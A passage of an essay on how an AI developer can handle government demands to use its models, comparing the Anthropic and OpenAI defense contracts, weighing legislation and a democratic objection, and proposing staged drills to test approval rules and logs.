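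OpenAI denies that it gave up the limits Anthropic wanted. It argues in *Our agreement with the Department of War* that its contract has better safeguards than Anthropic's original one because the models run only in the cloud, OpenAI operates its own safety systems, and its cleared staff stay involved. If OpenAI is right, the Pentagon was willing to accept a supplier with considerable technical control, and Anthropic lost the work over wording and a bad relationship as much as over substance. Critics see wide loopholes in OpenAI's contract, and if they are right, the uses Anthropic refused may have moved to a competitor.

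A fair estimate should subtract demands that the company refuses but a rival then carries out. In the first mix, the controls defeat about 14 official demands. If half of these were for work that any leading model could do, and rivals did all of that work, the total would fall from 44 to about 37. Refusals to hand over the company's own weights should not be subtracted in this way.

### Spending the money on legislation

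A law can bind every supplier at once, as well as the government. Forethought points out that Congress has to pass defense and intelligence bills every year, which gives campaigners regular chances to add new rules. It suggests requiring multi-party authorization inside the government's autonomous weapon systems, so that a single commander could not easily turn them on domestic opponents. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Government Surveillance Reform Act* (2026) supports a bipartisan bill to close loopholes in surveillance law that predate AI, and argues that closing them would not require restricting AI progress.

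This is a strong argument about how to spend a policy budget, but a weaker reason to cut a developer's security budget. The company would need approval rules and logs to guard against thieves and insiders even if Congress passed every one of these proposals. Making these rules and logs more useful against officials requires an intake team, some outside witnesses and lawyers on call, which cost little by comparison. Legislation may also take years, and a government demand could arrive before it passes.

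Turner concludes that society can't rely on principled people to stand firm. He wants binding contracts, independent auditors and review bodies that leaders can't quietly dissolve, and eventually legislation. His plan would let the company drop either standard once Congress enacted a rule at least as strong.

### The democratic objection

The *Harvard Law Review*'s *Developments in the Law* (2018) observed that technology companies hold "extraordinary power" when they decide how to answer government requests. Voters didn't elect these companies and can't remove a chief executive who withholds AI from a president they chose, though they can remove a president who misuses it. A company might also resist administrations it dislikes and help those it likes.

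Insisting that government demands take lawful form largely answers this objection. Congress decides which powers officials have and what conditions they must meet. An intake lawyer who asks which law a demand relies on is asking officials to respect those decisions, and an official who refuses to answer may be trying to avoid them. Formal process also lets judges review the government's case, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California did when it examined the written case against Anthropic and called the record "slim". By the same reasoning, Anthropic must respect the D.C. Circuit's ruling against it while that ruling stands.

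The reply doesn't justify everything a company might do. When Anthropic refused to drop two contract terms, it made a policy judgment about weapons and surveillance, exercising a supplier's ordinary freedom to choose what it sells. Congress can restrict that freedom. A keyholder who blocks a valid order because he dislikes the president has no such defense, and neither does a company that keeps checking a document after its lawyers are satisfied.

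A company can show good faith by applying the same procedure to demands it welcomes and demands it opposes. An auditor could use the log to compare how long each kind took. If welcome demands pass in an hour and unwelcome ones of similar difficulty take a week, critics have grounds for saying the company uses the procedure to stall.

### A drill

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the power to stop an AI system is only a claim until someone has used or tested it. The same is true of an approval rule. A company can test its controls by staging two demands, one by phone and one in writing.

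Only a few people should know about the drill, such as a board member, the general counsel and an outside observer. They need a decoy, perhaps a test model with worthless weights, so that a failure does no harm. They also need legal advice, because impersonating a federal official can be a crime. An actor could play an employee of an invented agency whose number the organizers have added to the company's directory, or a real agency might agree to take part.

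For the oral demand, the caller phones an engineer on a Friday afternoon, describes an emergency and asks them to remove the filters on one account within 90 minutes. The engineer should note the call and send the caller to the intake team. In a harder version, the chief executive makes the request.

A few weeks later, the organizers send a written order. Some orders should have a defect, such as the wrong signatory or a legal power that doesn't cover the action. Others should be valid in every respect the company can check, because a company that refuses every order has also failed. Once the keyholders approve one of these, the caller should ask for a second model "under the same order" to see whether anyone agrees.

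| What to measure | Mock oral demand | Mock order |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | Whether anyone changed a setting, and whether one person could have done so alone | Who approved, who refused, and whether anyone did more than the order required |
| How long it took | Minutes until the intake team heard about the call | Hours until the action was possible, and hours until lawyers had a motion ready |
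| What record remained | The caller, the time and the exact request | The document's hash, each keyholder's answer, and a proof that matches a witness's copy |

The observer should compare how long the lawyers and the keyholders each took on the mock order, since the lawyers need a motion ready before the keyholders finish. The observer should also note whether any objection changed what the company did. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider how many decisions changed after a challenge more informative than the number of stops.

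If the controls pass ten drills in a row, their true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. After thirty passes, it could still be about 10%. Drills also can't reproduce the fear of prosecution, so the controls will probably fail more often under real pressure.

The organizers should wait about six weeks before the last test, so that anything on a 30-day deletion schedule is gone. They should then give the observer only the log and the witnesses' hashes, and ask who made the demand, who agreed and what happened. A court would face the same gaps in the account, but years later, when fewer people could be questioned.
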